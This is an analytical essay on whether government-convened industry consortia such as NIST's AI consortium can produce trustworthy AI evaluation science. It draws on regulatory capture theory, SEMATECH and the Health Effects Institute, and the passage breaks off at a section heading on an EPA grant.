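# Can government-convened industry consortia produce trustworthy AI evaluation science?

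## What these consortia are and how to judge their tests

A government-convened consortium is a group of organisations, including competing companies, that a public body brings together under agreed rules to do technical work. Governments have used such groups, and similar but looser arrangements, in fields including chipmaking, air pollution and genomics. Since 2023 they have used them for artificial intelligence (AI), particularly for evaluation science, the study of how to test AI systems so that results are valid, repeatable and comparable. The companies that know most about these systems also sell them, so it is an open question whether the tests they help to write can be trusted.

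The American consortium began in November 2023, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited companies, universities, non-profits and other agencies to join an AI Safety Institute Consortium. The invitation, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), referred to a "new measurement science" for AI. NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026.

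Congress founded NIST as a measurement agency in 1901 because the country's "second-rate measurement infrastructure" lagged behind Britain's and Germany's and held its industry back, according to the agency's own history (NIST, 2009). It is part of the Department of Commerce, and IEEE's *NIST*, an overview from the engineers' association, describes it as non-regulatory, which means it cannot fine a company for a bad product. Its stated mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness through better measurement, so some concern for the success of American firms is part of its job and doesn't imply corruption.

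### Why rivals share research

Precompetitive research comes before the products on which rivals compete, so they can share its results. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium* uses a shorter definition from the software industry, "competitors sharing early stages of research that benefit all". Cost is the usual motive. *Opportunities and Challenges for Drug Development* puts the world's yearly spending on life-science research at about 250 billion euros, with even a large drug company contributing only a couple of billion. Any one firm therefore sees only a small part of what there is to know.

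A company that pays for a good test cannot easily stop its rivals from using it, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay. Customers are also unlikely to trust a test that the seller devised alone. Universities do not reliably supply these tests either. *Public-private partnerships as driving forces in the quest for innovative medicines* lists weak academic interest in standardising methods as one cause of slow drug development.

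A government can offer money, a meeting place that no competitor owns, and legal limits on what rivals tell one another. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, held that public money for pre-commercial research should go only to technologies that firms would not develop on their own. NIST's *Advanced Technology Program* (1994), a set of rules for co-funding industrial research, treated potential competitors' willingness to commit significant resources to a joint venture as evidence that the work was precompetitive, presumably because no firm would pay to give a rival something it could sell by itself. The rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also barred the partners from exchanging information on costs, sales, prices or marketing beyond what the research reasonably required.

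The rules on publication were looser. An earlier version of the 1994 rules said that the programme would encourage timely publication, but NIST removed that clause and left the decision to the funded parties. Universities feared that they would need their commercial partners' permission to publish. NIST answered that the partners would settle this by agreement and that companies could not dictate the outcome. Such discretion matters much more when the research produces a measurement that other people will rely on than when it produces a better alloy, where it does little harm.

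### Measuring cholesterol and measuring reasoning

Metrology is the science of measurement, including units, reference materials and the estimation of uncertainty. Cholesterol testing shows why it matters. In the late 1960s, according to NIST's *How Do You Measure Cholesterol in Blood Tests?*, two clinical laboratories could test the same blood sample and get different results, one 200 milligrams per deciliter, generally a healthy level, and the other 250, usually a high one. Some patients risked false reassurance, and others risked treatment they did not need.

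NIST's remedy was a reference material, a sample or dataset with well-established properties that laboratories use to check their methods. NIST introduced a cholesterol standard, a pure powder, in 1967 and has recertified it every few years since. A laboratory runs the powder through its own procedure, and because NIST has already established the powder's composition, a wrong result means the procedure is at fault.

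The certificate that comes with such a material gives each value an uncertainty, a margin within which the true value probably lies. According to NIST's *SRM Definitions*, the agency certifies a value only after investigating or accounting for every known or suspected source of bias. Ordinary laboratories are often less careful. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology*, a commentary on the metrologists' shared dictionary, suggests that understated uncertainties may be one reason so many results for the same quantity in the same material disagree. It also discusses the dictionary's term "measurand", the "quantity intended to be measured". Because of the word "intended", analysts must decide and state what they are trying to measure.

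That is easy for cholesterol, which is a molecule. An AI benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, usually aims to measure something less definite. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K, an old set of mathematics problems that is easy by current standards, as its worked example. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Construct validity is whether a test measures the property that its makers say it measures, so GSM8K's validity depends on how broad a property they claim. Bean and colleagues judged it generally valid for grade-school mathematics. They were more cautious about treating it as a test of "logical reasoning", because a model must also read the question correctly and do the arithmetic.

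There is no known quantity of reasoning to check a test against. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls an AI capability a construct, something that can't be measured directly the way height can, and sets out the indirect check that social scientists use. Scores on several mathematics benchmarks should broadly agree with one another (convergent validity), and the pattern of agreement should distinguish mathematical ability from other abilities (discriminant validity).

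A second weakness of GSM8K is that its questions are public, so they can end up in the text companies use to train their models. When researchers gave models new questions of the same kind, scores fell significantly, probably because the models had been trained on the originals. Testers can protect against this by using sequestered test data, which they keep from the people whose systems are being tested. Sequestering questions doesn't accuse anyone of cheating, since this kind of contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith.

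In a study by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity and 16% with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The sample comes from leading academic conferences up to 2024, so it may miss tests that companies released without peer review. It still gives a fair picture of what a new consortium had to start from, which was poor by the standards of a cholesterol laboratory.

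### The argument for including industry, and the argument against

The case for giving companies a place runs roughly as follows.

1. A useful test of an advanced AI system requires access to the system, data about it, and people who understand how it works.
2. The companies that build such systems hold much of all three.
3. A non-regulatory body such as NIST cannot compel them to share.
4. Therefore a public body that wants useful tests must give the companies a reason to take part.

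NIST (2023) took this position when it announced the consortium, saying that it would "rely heavily on engagement with industry and relevant stakeholders". It expected members to contribute models, data, expertise, infrastructure and space for visiting researchers. Premise 2 is hard to dispute for unreleased models. It is weaker for expertise, because the invitation also asked for psychometrics and economic analysis, which people outside AI companies can provide too. The larger problem is that even if companies must supply things to the testers, it does not follow that they should choose the tests or see the results before anyone else.

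The opposing argument starts from what companies want.

1. A company gains when a test makes its products look safe or capable, and loses when it does not.
2. Anyone who designs a test makes choices that no scientific rule settles, and those choices move the scores.
3. A company with a part in those choices will tend, knowingly or not, to favour the flattering ones.
4. Outsiders, who lack the company's information, will seldom notice.
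5. Therefore tests that companies help to design will tend to flatter their products.

Premise 2 has good support. Of the reviewed benchmarks that defined the phenomenon they measured, 47.8% used a contested definition; "harmlessness" is a typical example. Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and statistical studies of sponsored research are relevant to it. Consortia complicate it because their members are rivals, so a test that favours one member disadvantages another. This rivalry guards against bias only where the members' interests conflict. Rivals may compete for first place in a ranking and still all prefer to avoid a test on which they would all do badly. Premise 4 is the one that rules can change most directly, by giving outsiders access to the method and results.

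The two arguments are compatible. Someone can accept that testers need the companies' models and still hold that the companies should have no vote on the questions. Whether a given consortium can let companies supply models without controlling the questions depends on its rules and on how its members behave under them.

### Capture

A public body or consortium is captured when its work is steered towards the interests of a party with a stake in the result and away from the public purpose. The theory was first developed about regulators. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry can ask the state for subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures against substitute products and fixed prices. It often succeeds because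 voters cannot practically inform themselves and vote on every such question, so they leave the decisions to representatives with wide discretion, while the industry has a strong reason to follow them closely.

Stigler's worked example concerns a technical limit. By the early 1930s every American state restricted the weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Stigler found that limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where the roads were better, and where the average rail haul was longer, so that trucks threatened the railways less. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. In Texas and Louisiana a truck serving two or more railway stations could carry 7,000 pounds, while a truck serving only one, which did not compete with the railway,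 could carry 14,000, a difference that no theory of road damage explains.

Stigler's article was enormously influential, although it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) make the more basic objection that Stigler and many of his followers inferred a rule's purpose from its effects. Almost any policy benefits somebody, so a search for winners will nearly always find some. On their account, a critic who alleges capture must offer a model of the public interest that evidence could overturn, show that policy moved away from it towards the special interest, and show that the interested party intentionally acted in a way that plausibly caused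 an appreciable part of that move.

That standard is demanding, and few technical committees' records will fully meet it. Without evidence of intent, it is safer to claim only that a test favoured an industry, which may still be a serious problem. Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak if the public still gains from the regulation, though less than it should, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. Tests can be judged the same way, since one with a few soft questions may still inform people, but one that falsely reassures them can be worse than no test.

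Capture can happen in several ways, which call for different remedies. One is through control of the agenda, since a company that can keep awkward questions off it doesn't need to falsify any answers. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as neglected risks of AI, traces current safety priorities to corporate-led initiatives and technical research publications. Capture can also come from depending on members for information, because officials who learn what a system can do only from its maker will find it hard to contradict the maker. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists this information asymmetry, along with rapid innovation and concentrated resources, among the reasons AI is especially prone to capture.

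A shared outlook is harder to see. Carpenter and Moss describe regulators who, after long contact with an industry, struggle to imagine another way to approach its problems. They quote the lawyer Richard Olney, who in 1892 advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new railway commission because, as it aged, it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". They add that this was a prediction and proves nothing about what the commission did. Staff who move between regulators and industry can produce the same outlook faster. *Both eyes open* (2023) observes that the people qualified to regulate AI are often those qualified to work for AI companies, and warns of groupthink about what the risks are. Banning such people would also remove much of the competence.

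The last possible source of influence is the convening government, which theories about industry tend to overlook. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that many interests besides the regulated industry could try to sway an AI regulator. Ministers have interests too. They may want their country's companies to look good, a foreign rival's to look bad, or a subject dropped because a predecessor cared about it. NIST's 2023 invitation described the consortium's project as serving priorities set by an executive order, which a later president can revoke.

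### What counts as trustworthy, and five questions

In the cases that follow, a consortium's test results count as trustworthy if they meet four conditions. First, they are valid, meaning that the test measures what its makers say it measures. Second, they are repeatable, meaning that another competent tester gets the same answer within the stated uncertainty, which the two cholesterol laboratories did not. Third, the consortium publishes the results whatever they show. Fourth, people with no stake in the outcome accept the results after examining them properly. Such people can all be wrong, so their acceptance doesn't prove the results are true, but it is evidence that doesn't rest on the members' word.

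Results can meet one condition and fail another. A test may be repeatable but measure the wrong thing, and a valid test may lose its value because its sponsors publish only favorable results. Five questions about how the work was organized help find these failures.

1. Who chooses what is measured? This is where control of the agenda would show.
2. Who holds and runs the test? A company that has the questions in advance can train for them, and one that tests its own product can try again until the score improves.
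3. Who can delay publication? A right to check a draft for trade secrets is easy to defend, but without a time limit it can work as a veto.
4. Who pays? The source of the money matters, and so does whether the payer can withdraw it after an unwelcome result.
5. Who outside checks the result? An outsider needs enough of the data and method to be able to find the consortium wrong.

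## SEMATECH: chipmakers and the US Defense Department, 1987 to 1996

SEMATECH, short for semiconductor manufacturing technology, was a research consortium that fourteen American chip and computer companies formed in 1987 to improve chipmaking in the United States. The Defense Department paid about half of its budget of roughly $200 million a year until 1996. Other industries soon cited it as a model for their own joint research with the government. SEMATECH evaluated chipmaking machines as well as developing them, so it is also relevant to testing.

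### Why the companies and the government joined forces

Japan replaced the United States as the leading producer of semiconductors in 1985. At a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*, Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, said American firms designed devices well but manufactured them badly. He said American plants got 80 to 90 percent of their wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, to the end of the production line, compared with 98 percent in Japanese plants. With the same equipment, the Japanese plants also turned out two to three times as many wafers in a given time.

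The Defense Department was worried about weapons. An advisory task force compared 25 semiconductor products and processes and found Japanese companies ahead in 12, American companies ahead in 5, and the two roughly even in 8. *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989) reports these findings and was the first of several reviews by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). Congress authorised the department's grants in December 1987.

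The members owned about 80 percent of American chipmaking capacity, and meetings between such rivals carried legal risk. A private party that wins an American antitrust suit can normally collect three times its losses. *Collaborative R&D*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 removed this tripling for firms that registered their joint research with the Justice Department. Partners could still be sued, but for smaller damages. Moore said that fear of antitrust law had previously kept chipmakers from talking openly except at certain conferences. The Act was probably not enough by itself. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who introduced the symposium's session on SEMATECH, thought the consortium would probably not have formed without the government, whose participation made most companies feel they could not risk being left out.

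Each member paid 1 percent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The Defense Department matched the members' money up to $100 million a year, and funds from all levels of government could not exceed half the cost of the research. Every member had a seat on the board, and an association of equipment and materials suppliers had one vote. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which oversaw the grant, approved the yearly plans but had no vote on the board. Congress wanted industry to lead, so it limited the department's power to change the research programme.

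### From chip processes to machines

SEMATECH first planned to make chips. According to the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989), it would demonstrate factory-scale production of two kinds of memory chip with features 0.8 microns wide, then move to 0.5 microns, and finally regain world leadership. The consortium meant to spend more than 80 percent of its budget in-house, largely on building and running a factory in Austin, Texas, that would use memory technology from IBM and AT&T.

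This went badly. Moore told the National Research Council that some members expected to receive the next generation of chip technology and others wanted joint research on manufacturing, and the consortium found that it could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume. Members also had reason to withhold information, because a firm's methods for getting more good chips from a wafer are trade secrets and the other members were its competitors. GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) reports that when members did begin to share information, many discovered that they had been protecting similar secrets.

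Members found it easier to agree on machines, because they bought them from outside suppliers and a better machine could help every buyer. Many of these suppliers were small companies with a single product. In 1989 an internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, a share low enough to threaten the suppliers' survival. In response, SEMATECH shifted money to projects with equipment makers. Spending on these projects rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million of a $233 million budget in 1991, according to trade-press figures cited in *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996). The consortium cut its work on manufacturing processes and dropped the testing and packaging of finished chips.

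Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994), in *SEMATECH and collaborative research*, treat this change as the main lesson for designing a consortium. SEMATECH found it hard to develop next-generation manufacturing technology, its original aim, but achieved significant tangible results when it pursued the more modest aims of developing generic technology and strengthening the equipment industry. The members had settled on work that served their shared interests. That work also served the Defense Department, which wanted American suppliers to survive, but what rivals can agree to study is not necessarily what the public most needs to know.

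### Measuring the machines

SEMATECH developed common methods for evaluating and qualifying equipment. Qualifying a machine means showing that it performs as specified before a factory depends on it. The project milestones listed by GAO were to define the specifications, then deliver the machine to SEMATECH, then characterise it (measure how it behaves) and complete the qualification analysis. Members sometimes tried improved machines on their own production lines.

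Measuring reliability required the same shared approach, because a buyer and a seller can compare failure rates only if they agree on what counts as a failure. The federal Sandia National Laboratories lent suppliers its expertise in reliability. Under guidelines that members approved in June 1990, chipmakers were also to tell their main suppliers how machines performed over long periods in the factory, including any recurring problems. A small supplier could hardly have collected this information on its own.

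The consortium also built a cost-of-ownership model for manufacturing tools. Such a model adds the costs of upkeep, lost production time and spoiled wafers to the purchase price, so a machine with a low price can cost more overall if it often breaks down. This improved construct validity, because chipmakers want to know how much it costs to make good chips with a machine, and the purchase price is a poor measure of that.

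Executives from member companies told GAO for a 1991 review that the equipment improvement and qualification programmes had helped their operations. One member said the industry would not have adopted common standards and practices if companies had kept acting alone.

### What membership was worth

Irwin and Klenow tested two explanations for why firms joined SEMATECH. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, members bind one another to fund research that each would otherwise leave to others because it also benefits rivals, so their total research spending should rise. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members stop duplicating one another's research, so their total spending should fall.

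A simplified version of their model shows how far a firm's research spending could fall. Suppose that fourteen equal firms each contribute 1 percent of sales and the government doubles the pool. Each firm then has access to research costing 28 percent of its own sales. If a dollar of consortium research replaces θ dollars of the firm's own, the firm can cut its own research by 28θ percent of sales. Its total research spending, including its contribution, then falls by (28θ − 1) percent of sales.

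The data covered 71 American semiconductor firms, including six of the fourteen members, between 1970 and 1993, with 689 yearly observations in total. Irwin and Klenow estimated the effect of membership on the ratio of research spending to sales, controlling for the previous year's ratio, the firm, its age and the year. They needed the comparison with non-members because members' average ratio rose, from 10.5 percent before 1988 to 11.4 percent afterwards, but non-members' rose more, from 7.4 to 11.3 percent.

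They estimated that membership lowered the ratio by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. Taking 1.4 points as typical, they calculated that members spent about $300 million less on research in 1991 than they would have without SEMATECH, which cut the whole industry's research spending by 9 percent. The same figures imply a cut of about 12 percent for the members themselves. In the simplified model, θ would then be about 0.09, so each consortium dollar replaced only nine cents of a member's own research spending, but each member had access to 28 consortium dollars for every dollar it paid.

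Irwin and Klenow concluded that the sharing hypothesis fitted the evidence better than the commitment hypothesis. They also concluded that sharing doesn't justify a subsidy, because firms that save money by pooling research should be willing to do it without one. They found no clear effect on investment or productivity.

Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, dispute both Irwin and Klenow's inference and their numbers. Sharing research can raise a firm's research spending as well as lower it, because the lower cost may justify projects the firm would otherwise have rejected. Flamm and Wang could not reproduce many of the published results with the original data. They found that Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of estimates, and that one published effect of −1.04 points should have been −0.01. Twelve of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making or designing semiconductors.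 Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and five more years of data, but the estimates remained unstable and their margins of error large. They still thought that SEMATECH had probably reduced members' research spending somewhat. That seems reasonable, but the 9 percent figure is unreliable.

Direct estimates of the benefits are no more reliable. Albert Link, David Teece and William Finan calculated members' rate of return on a sample of projects completed by April 1993. Companies had never tracked the value of these benefits consistently, so Flamm and Wang call the survey answers "somewhat suspect". Link, Teece and Finan thought their rates were probably too low, because they counted a benefit as zero when a company would not put a number on it. *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research* (Link and Finan, 1997) says that such studies are rare because managers and member companies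 expect them to be cumbersome and lack rigour. Intel believed that it saved $200 million to $300 million from yearly investments of about $17 million, but this is one satisfied member's estimate of its own savings.

Better evidence comes from what members did when the subsidy ended in 1996. They kept SEMATECH going and paid more than they had before.

### Did SEMATECH revive the industry?

American chipmakers regained much of their lost market share, and SEMATECH often gets part of the credit. Moore said it was certainly one of many factors. He also said that Intel was by then paying more in taxes each quarter than the government had invested in SEMATECH in total, about $850 million. That comparison is evidence of a good investment only if SEMATECH caused a good share of Intel's profits.

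There are other explanations for the American chipmakers' recovery. The dollar fell substantially, which made American chips cheaper abroad. A 1986 trade agreement with Japan reduced foreign competition, and demand shifted from memory chips towards microprocessors. Irwin and Klenow thought these changes might account for most of the recovery.

The timing supports them. The industry's profits began to recover in 1988, before SEMATECH's factory was running. SEMATECH installed its first manufacturing equipment in October of that year and did not turn to suppliers until 1989, so it can hardly have started the recovery.

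The case that SEMATECH helped is stronger for the equipment makers, whose market share recovered at about the time its work on machines began to have an effect. In 1992 GAO judged the consortium on schedule to show by the end of the year that it could make state-of-the-art chips using only American equipment. American equipment would then match Japan's, though Japanese manufacturers would still have higher yields and lower costs. GAO concluded that such a consortium could improve an industry's technological position. Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992) called SEMATECH's record "a warning rather than a blueprint". SEMATECH probably helped American equipment makers survive, but the evidence does not show that it rescued the chip industry.

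### The firms that left and the firms that stayed out

LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced their withdrawal in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. All three had joined to develop processes for more advanced chips. They objected to the new agenda, complaining that SEMATECH was now giving cash to equipment companies.

SEMATECH's dues were 2 percent of sales for a company selling $50 million of chips a year but only half a percent for one selling $3 billion. Executives at Cypress Semiconductor and other small companies said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers to work in Austin for a year or more. A member's contribution also largely determined how many staff it could send, which ranged from 3 to 27 in September 1989.

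There is less evidence that large firms used these advantages to set the agenda. Irwin and Klenow write only that larger members "reputedly" had more influence. GAO surveyed ten non-member companies, which had little reason to flatter SEMATECH. Most had received slight benefits at best, but five of the ten companies' executives thought SEMATECH was improving the American industry's position at least moderately.

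### Who controlled the work, and what that implies for testing

SEMATECH's member companies chose what it measured. DARPA could bargain over its grant but did not pick the projects. In 1988 it got SEMATECH to provide more detailed plans and promise to spend at least 20 percent of its budget on outside research. SEMATECH ran the qualification work with a technical staff of about 400, more than half of them on loan from the members.

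Members also controlled when outsiders benefited. SEMATECH at first licensed its knowledge exclusively to members for two years and barred suppliers from selling equipment developed with its help to anyone else for one year. It relaxed the equipment rule in 1991 after non-members and suppliers protested, but members kept the right to order first. These rules put members' needs first, though they delayed outsiders' access to technology rather than letting members veto unwelcome findings.

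The government and the members nominally split the cost evenly, and any member could withdraw its money on two years' notice. GAO found that five members had included at least $3.7 million of SEMATECH costs in overheads charged to federal contracts, so the government paid slightly more than half.

Outside checks concentrated on money and management. An accountant certified the members' contributions, and GAO read plans and interviewed participants rather than retesting the machines. Congress had also created an advisory council of officials and business leaders, but it had not met by November 1989 because the Defense Department had not nominated the council's industry members. GAO nevertheless records that a report issued in the council's name in May 1989 recommended another $100 million.

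These would be poor answers for a body that judges products. They did little harm at SEMATECH because the members were customers testing machines they meant to buy, and if a test passed a bad machine, they would suffer the stoppages and spoiled wafers. An AI company that helps test its own models is the seller, so a lenient test benefits it. Much of the harm from a missed fault may fall on people who had no part in the test and cannot trace the harm back to it.

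SEMATECH's success at research is therefore weak evidence that a similar body could judge its members' products. The best sign of SEMATECH's worth was that its members kept paying for it without a subsidy. The same sign would be ambiguous for a testing body, since companies might pay because its science was good or because its tests were easy to pass.

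## The Health Effects Institute: pollution research paid for by carmakers and their regulator

The Health Effects Institute, a non-profit organisation in Boston, funds research on how air pollution affects health. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which limits vehicle exhaust, set it up with the motor industry in 1980, and the two have shared most of its costs since. In slides on its history, the institute traces its origin to talks in 1978 and 1979 between the EPA's head and the industry's chief executives, who wanted "a better way to produce science we can trust". GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review requested by Congress, counted 24 automobile and engine makers among the funders.

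Carmakers sell the product the institute studies, unlike SEMATECH's members, who tested machines as buyers. Evidence of harm can lead to rules that cost carmakers a great deal. EPA also has a stake, because it must defend those rules against companies that call the science weak. Each side therefore had reason to distrust research the other paid for alone.

### How the institute separates the money from the results

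The institute's board of directors separates the sponsors from the scientists, and it appoints the scientific committees without asking the sponsors. Its first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor, who served until 2001. Both sponsors approve the directors, but no director may be affiliated with a sponsor. That ban covers only the sponsors themselves, and in 2025 one director also chaired the board of the Auto Club Group, a motorists' association.

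The Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) and its web page *HEI's Research and Review Processes* describe how a study passes through the system.

1. The institute asks sponsors, other public bodies, campaign groups and scientists what it should study, and draws up a five-year plan. A Research Committee of outside experts sets the final priorities.
2. The committee publishes a request for applications. Sponsors may suggest topics and comment on the draft.
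3. Other experts score the applications, the committee chooses among the best, and the directors approve both the choice and the way the committee made it. Sponsors take no part.
4. While a study runs, the committee reads progress reports. Third-party auditors check any study that involves human subjects or that regulators are likely to use.
5. Once the investigators submit a final report, the Research Committee's role ends. A separate Review Committee sends the report to outside reviewers, asks for revisions and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses.
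6. The institute publishes the report and the commentary together, free of charge, whether the findings are positive or negative.

A committee that chose a study and supervised it for years will probably want it to have been worthwhile, whoever paid for it. The separation in step 5 addresses this bias, because the Review Committee had no part in choosing or supervising the study. Its commentary appears alongside the report, so readers see the criticism as well as the result. The reviews cost little compared with the research. In the year to June 2025, the institute spent about $400,000 on reviewing studies and $4.8 million on the studies themselves.

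The institute also never recommends policy. It may report that a pollutant shortens lives, but it doesn't say what the legal limit should be. If it did, it would be siding with one sponsor against the other, and the losing sponsor could then dismiss the research along with the advice.

These rules leave the sponsors some influence over the agenda, because every five years the sponsors decide whether to renew their funding based on the new plan. A committee that knows this may avoid a topic that would drive a sponsor away, and nobody outside would be able to tell.

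### The Six Cities dispute

The main test of the design came from two studies the institute had not run. In the Harvard Six Cities study, researchers recruited adults at random from six American communities between 1974 and 1977, recorded their smoking, education, weight and lung function, and tracked who died. *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality*, a later follow-up, analysed 8,096 participants. The American Cancer Society study drew on a much larger group, about 1.2 million volunteers, but included only those in metropolitan areas with pollution data. Both studies linked deaths to fine particles, known as PM2.5 because they measure no more than 2.5 micrometres across.

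The published relative risks were 1.26 for Six Cities and 1.17 for the Cancer Society study. A relative risk of 1.26 means that people in the most polluted city died at a rate 26 percent higher than people in the least polluted one, after adjustment for smoking and other differences. The Cox model, the usual tool for such data, treats a person's death rate as a baseline multiplied by e^(βx), where x is the pollution level and β is the strength of its effect. The relative risk between two places is e^(βd), where d is the difference in their pollution. Later papers usually report the increase in the death rate for every 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air, which was 13 to 16 percent in the original Six Cities study and its follow-up. At 13 percent, a relative risk of 1.26 corresponds to a difference of about 19 micrograms per cubic metre between the most and least polluted cities.

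EPA relied on both studies when it set its first PM2.5 limits in 1997. Arnett (2010) sets out the opponents' case in *The EPA's Fine Particulate Matter PM2.5 Standards, Lung Disease and Mortality*, a paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation. Supporters claimed that the limits would prevent 20,000 deaths and save $69 billion to $144 billion a year at a cost of $6.3 billion. Arnett put the cost at $70 billion a year or more and called the link between PM2.5 and deaths weak. The scientific objection deserves an answer, because when a relative risk is only slightly above 1, a modest difference between cities in income or health care could produce it even if pollution had no effect, a problem statisticians call confounding.

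Lawmakers and industry groups questioned whether the studies were reliable, but the participants' records were private. EPA, industry and non-governmental organisations then all called for an independent reanalysis, according to *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study, Part I* (Krewski, Burnett and colleagues, 2005). Because they had asked for the reanalysis before anyone knew its result, the result was harder to reject.

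The institute ran the project, and the data went to a team led by Daniel Krewski, not to the companies that disputed the findings. Krewski, Burnett and colleagues reported the work in *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society Study* (2000). They first audited a sample of the original data and recalculated the published numbers. They then varied the statistical model and the method of analysis to see whether the link between pollution and deaths depended on the original researchers' choices.

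For the Cancer Society data, they tested explanations such as education, income, poverty and unemployment. The first stage of their model estimated how death rates differed between cities after allowing for the characteristics of individual residents. The second compared those differences with each city's pollution and social conditions. *Non-Chemical Stressors and Cumulative Risk Assessment*, a later review, reports that these city-level conditions did not confound the result.

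The reanalysis confirmed the original findings, according to the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025). The institute published the reanalysis with a commentary from its Review Committee and a contribution from the original investigators. The results answered the charge that the Harvard and Cancer Society researchers had made mistakes or chosen a convenient statistical model. They couldn't show that a study of different people would reach the same findings, because Krewski's team used data from the same participants.

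Most later studies of that second question support the original result. The institute paid for a longer follow-up of the Cancer Society group, which DieselNet, a technical guide to diesel emissions, describes as covering 18 years and 116 cities. Krewski, the former referee, led this study too, by then as one of the institute's grantees. A separate study of male health professionals in the Northeast and Midwest found no link between fine particles and overall deaths. *Particulate Matter Exposures, Mortality, and Cardiovascular Disease*, which reports that study, contrasts this finding with the Six Cities and Cancer Society results. One such study doesn't overturn the others, but it shows why checking the arithmetic of the two original studies could not settle the matter. The check also didn't persuade every opponent, and Arnett was still calling the link weak ten years later.

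The institute has since arranged some comparisons in advance. It funded three teams to study low levels of pollution in Canada, the United States and Europe. According to *Assessing Adverse Health Effects of Long-Term Exposure to Low Levels*, the teams used the same pollution estimates, the same definition of death and, as far as possible, the same statistical models for a joint analysis of 81 million people aged 65 or over. This makes it easier to tell a real difference between populations from a difference in method. The institute acknowledges in its plan that the association varied in size and shape within and across the three studies.

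### The software error of 2002

Six Cities followed people for years, whereas time-series studies test whether more people in a city die on or just after days when the air is worse. The institute had funded one of the largest time-series studies, the National Morbidity, Mortality, and Air Pollution Study.

In 2002 investigators at Johns Hopkins University and Canada's health ministry found a problem with the software used to fit the statistical model behind most time-series studies. The software worked by repeated approximation, and its default setting let it stop before the estimates had settled. As a result, many published estimates of the effect of pollution on daily deaths were too high.

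The institute published corrections the following year in *Revised Analyses of Time-Series Studies of Air Pollution and Health* (2003). The first part covered the institute's own study, and the second covered other studies that EPA had selected. Ideally, someone other than a sponsor would have chosen which studies to recheck, though EPA presumably picked those it was relying on for its rules. The error did not affect the 2000 reanalysis, which used a different kind of model.

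This episode is better evidence of the institute's honesty than of its ability to catch errors. It published a correction that weakened evidence it had paid for, even though critics of EPA could be expected to use the correction. But its review process had missed the problem, which university and government scientists found. Reviewers normally ask whether a method suits the question and seldom check when the software stops calculating. Another team could have repeated the analysis on the same data with the same default setting and gotten the same wrong answer.

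### Results that sponsors would not have chosen

Several of the institute's reports reached conclusions unfavorable to carmakers, which suggests that its sponsors' money did not shape its findings the way statistical studies suggest industry money often does in medicine. Its 2010 review of research on traffic pollution found strong evidence that exposure makes asthma worse in children. A second review, finished in 2022, covered more than 350 studies and linked long-term exposure to several other kinds of illness.

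The institute has also published results unwelcome to regulators. A 2025 study found that local measures to reduce traffic congestion seemed to do little to prevent poor birth outcomes, although national exhaust limits had probably helped. These examples come from the institute's own publications, and it has an interest in appearing independent. Still, a body that favored one sponsor would be unlikely to publish both kinds of result.

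EPA uses the institute's research heavily, citing 38 of its reports in the agency's latest scientific assessments of four major pollutants. These citations are weaker evidence of outside acceptance than the joint request for the reanalysis, because EPA helps pay for the work and usually wants support for its pollution limits. The joint request came from parties who disagreed about almost everything else.

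### Slowness and access to data

Careful review takes time. In May 2020, the institute invited proposals for research on air pollution and COVID-19. Its report on deaths during the early lockdowns came out in March 2025, and another COVID-19 study was still under review at the end of that year. A newer programme on oil and gas began in 2019, made its first research awards in 2022 and published its first research reports in 2025. The reanalysis appeared three years after EPA set the limits it was meant to test.

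The delay is defensible for research on air pollution, because the health effects of fine particles change little in five years and a rule costing billions should have a sound basis. That defence would be poor for tests of a product that its maker replaces every few months. Some of the delay has little to do with the rules that protect independence, since long-term health studies are slow whoever pays for them.

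The argument over data has lasted longer. The institute requires its researchers to share data as far as is feasible, but confidentiality limits what they can release, and they have made only some of the data for the low-pollution studies public. The approach used in 2000 protects privacy by giving one trusted team access to all the data, so critics who want to run their own analysis must instead trust a team that somebody else chose. Open data would be a stronger check, but where privacy rules it out, an audit by a team that both sides accept is a reasonable substitute.

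### A smaller grant from EPA

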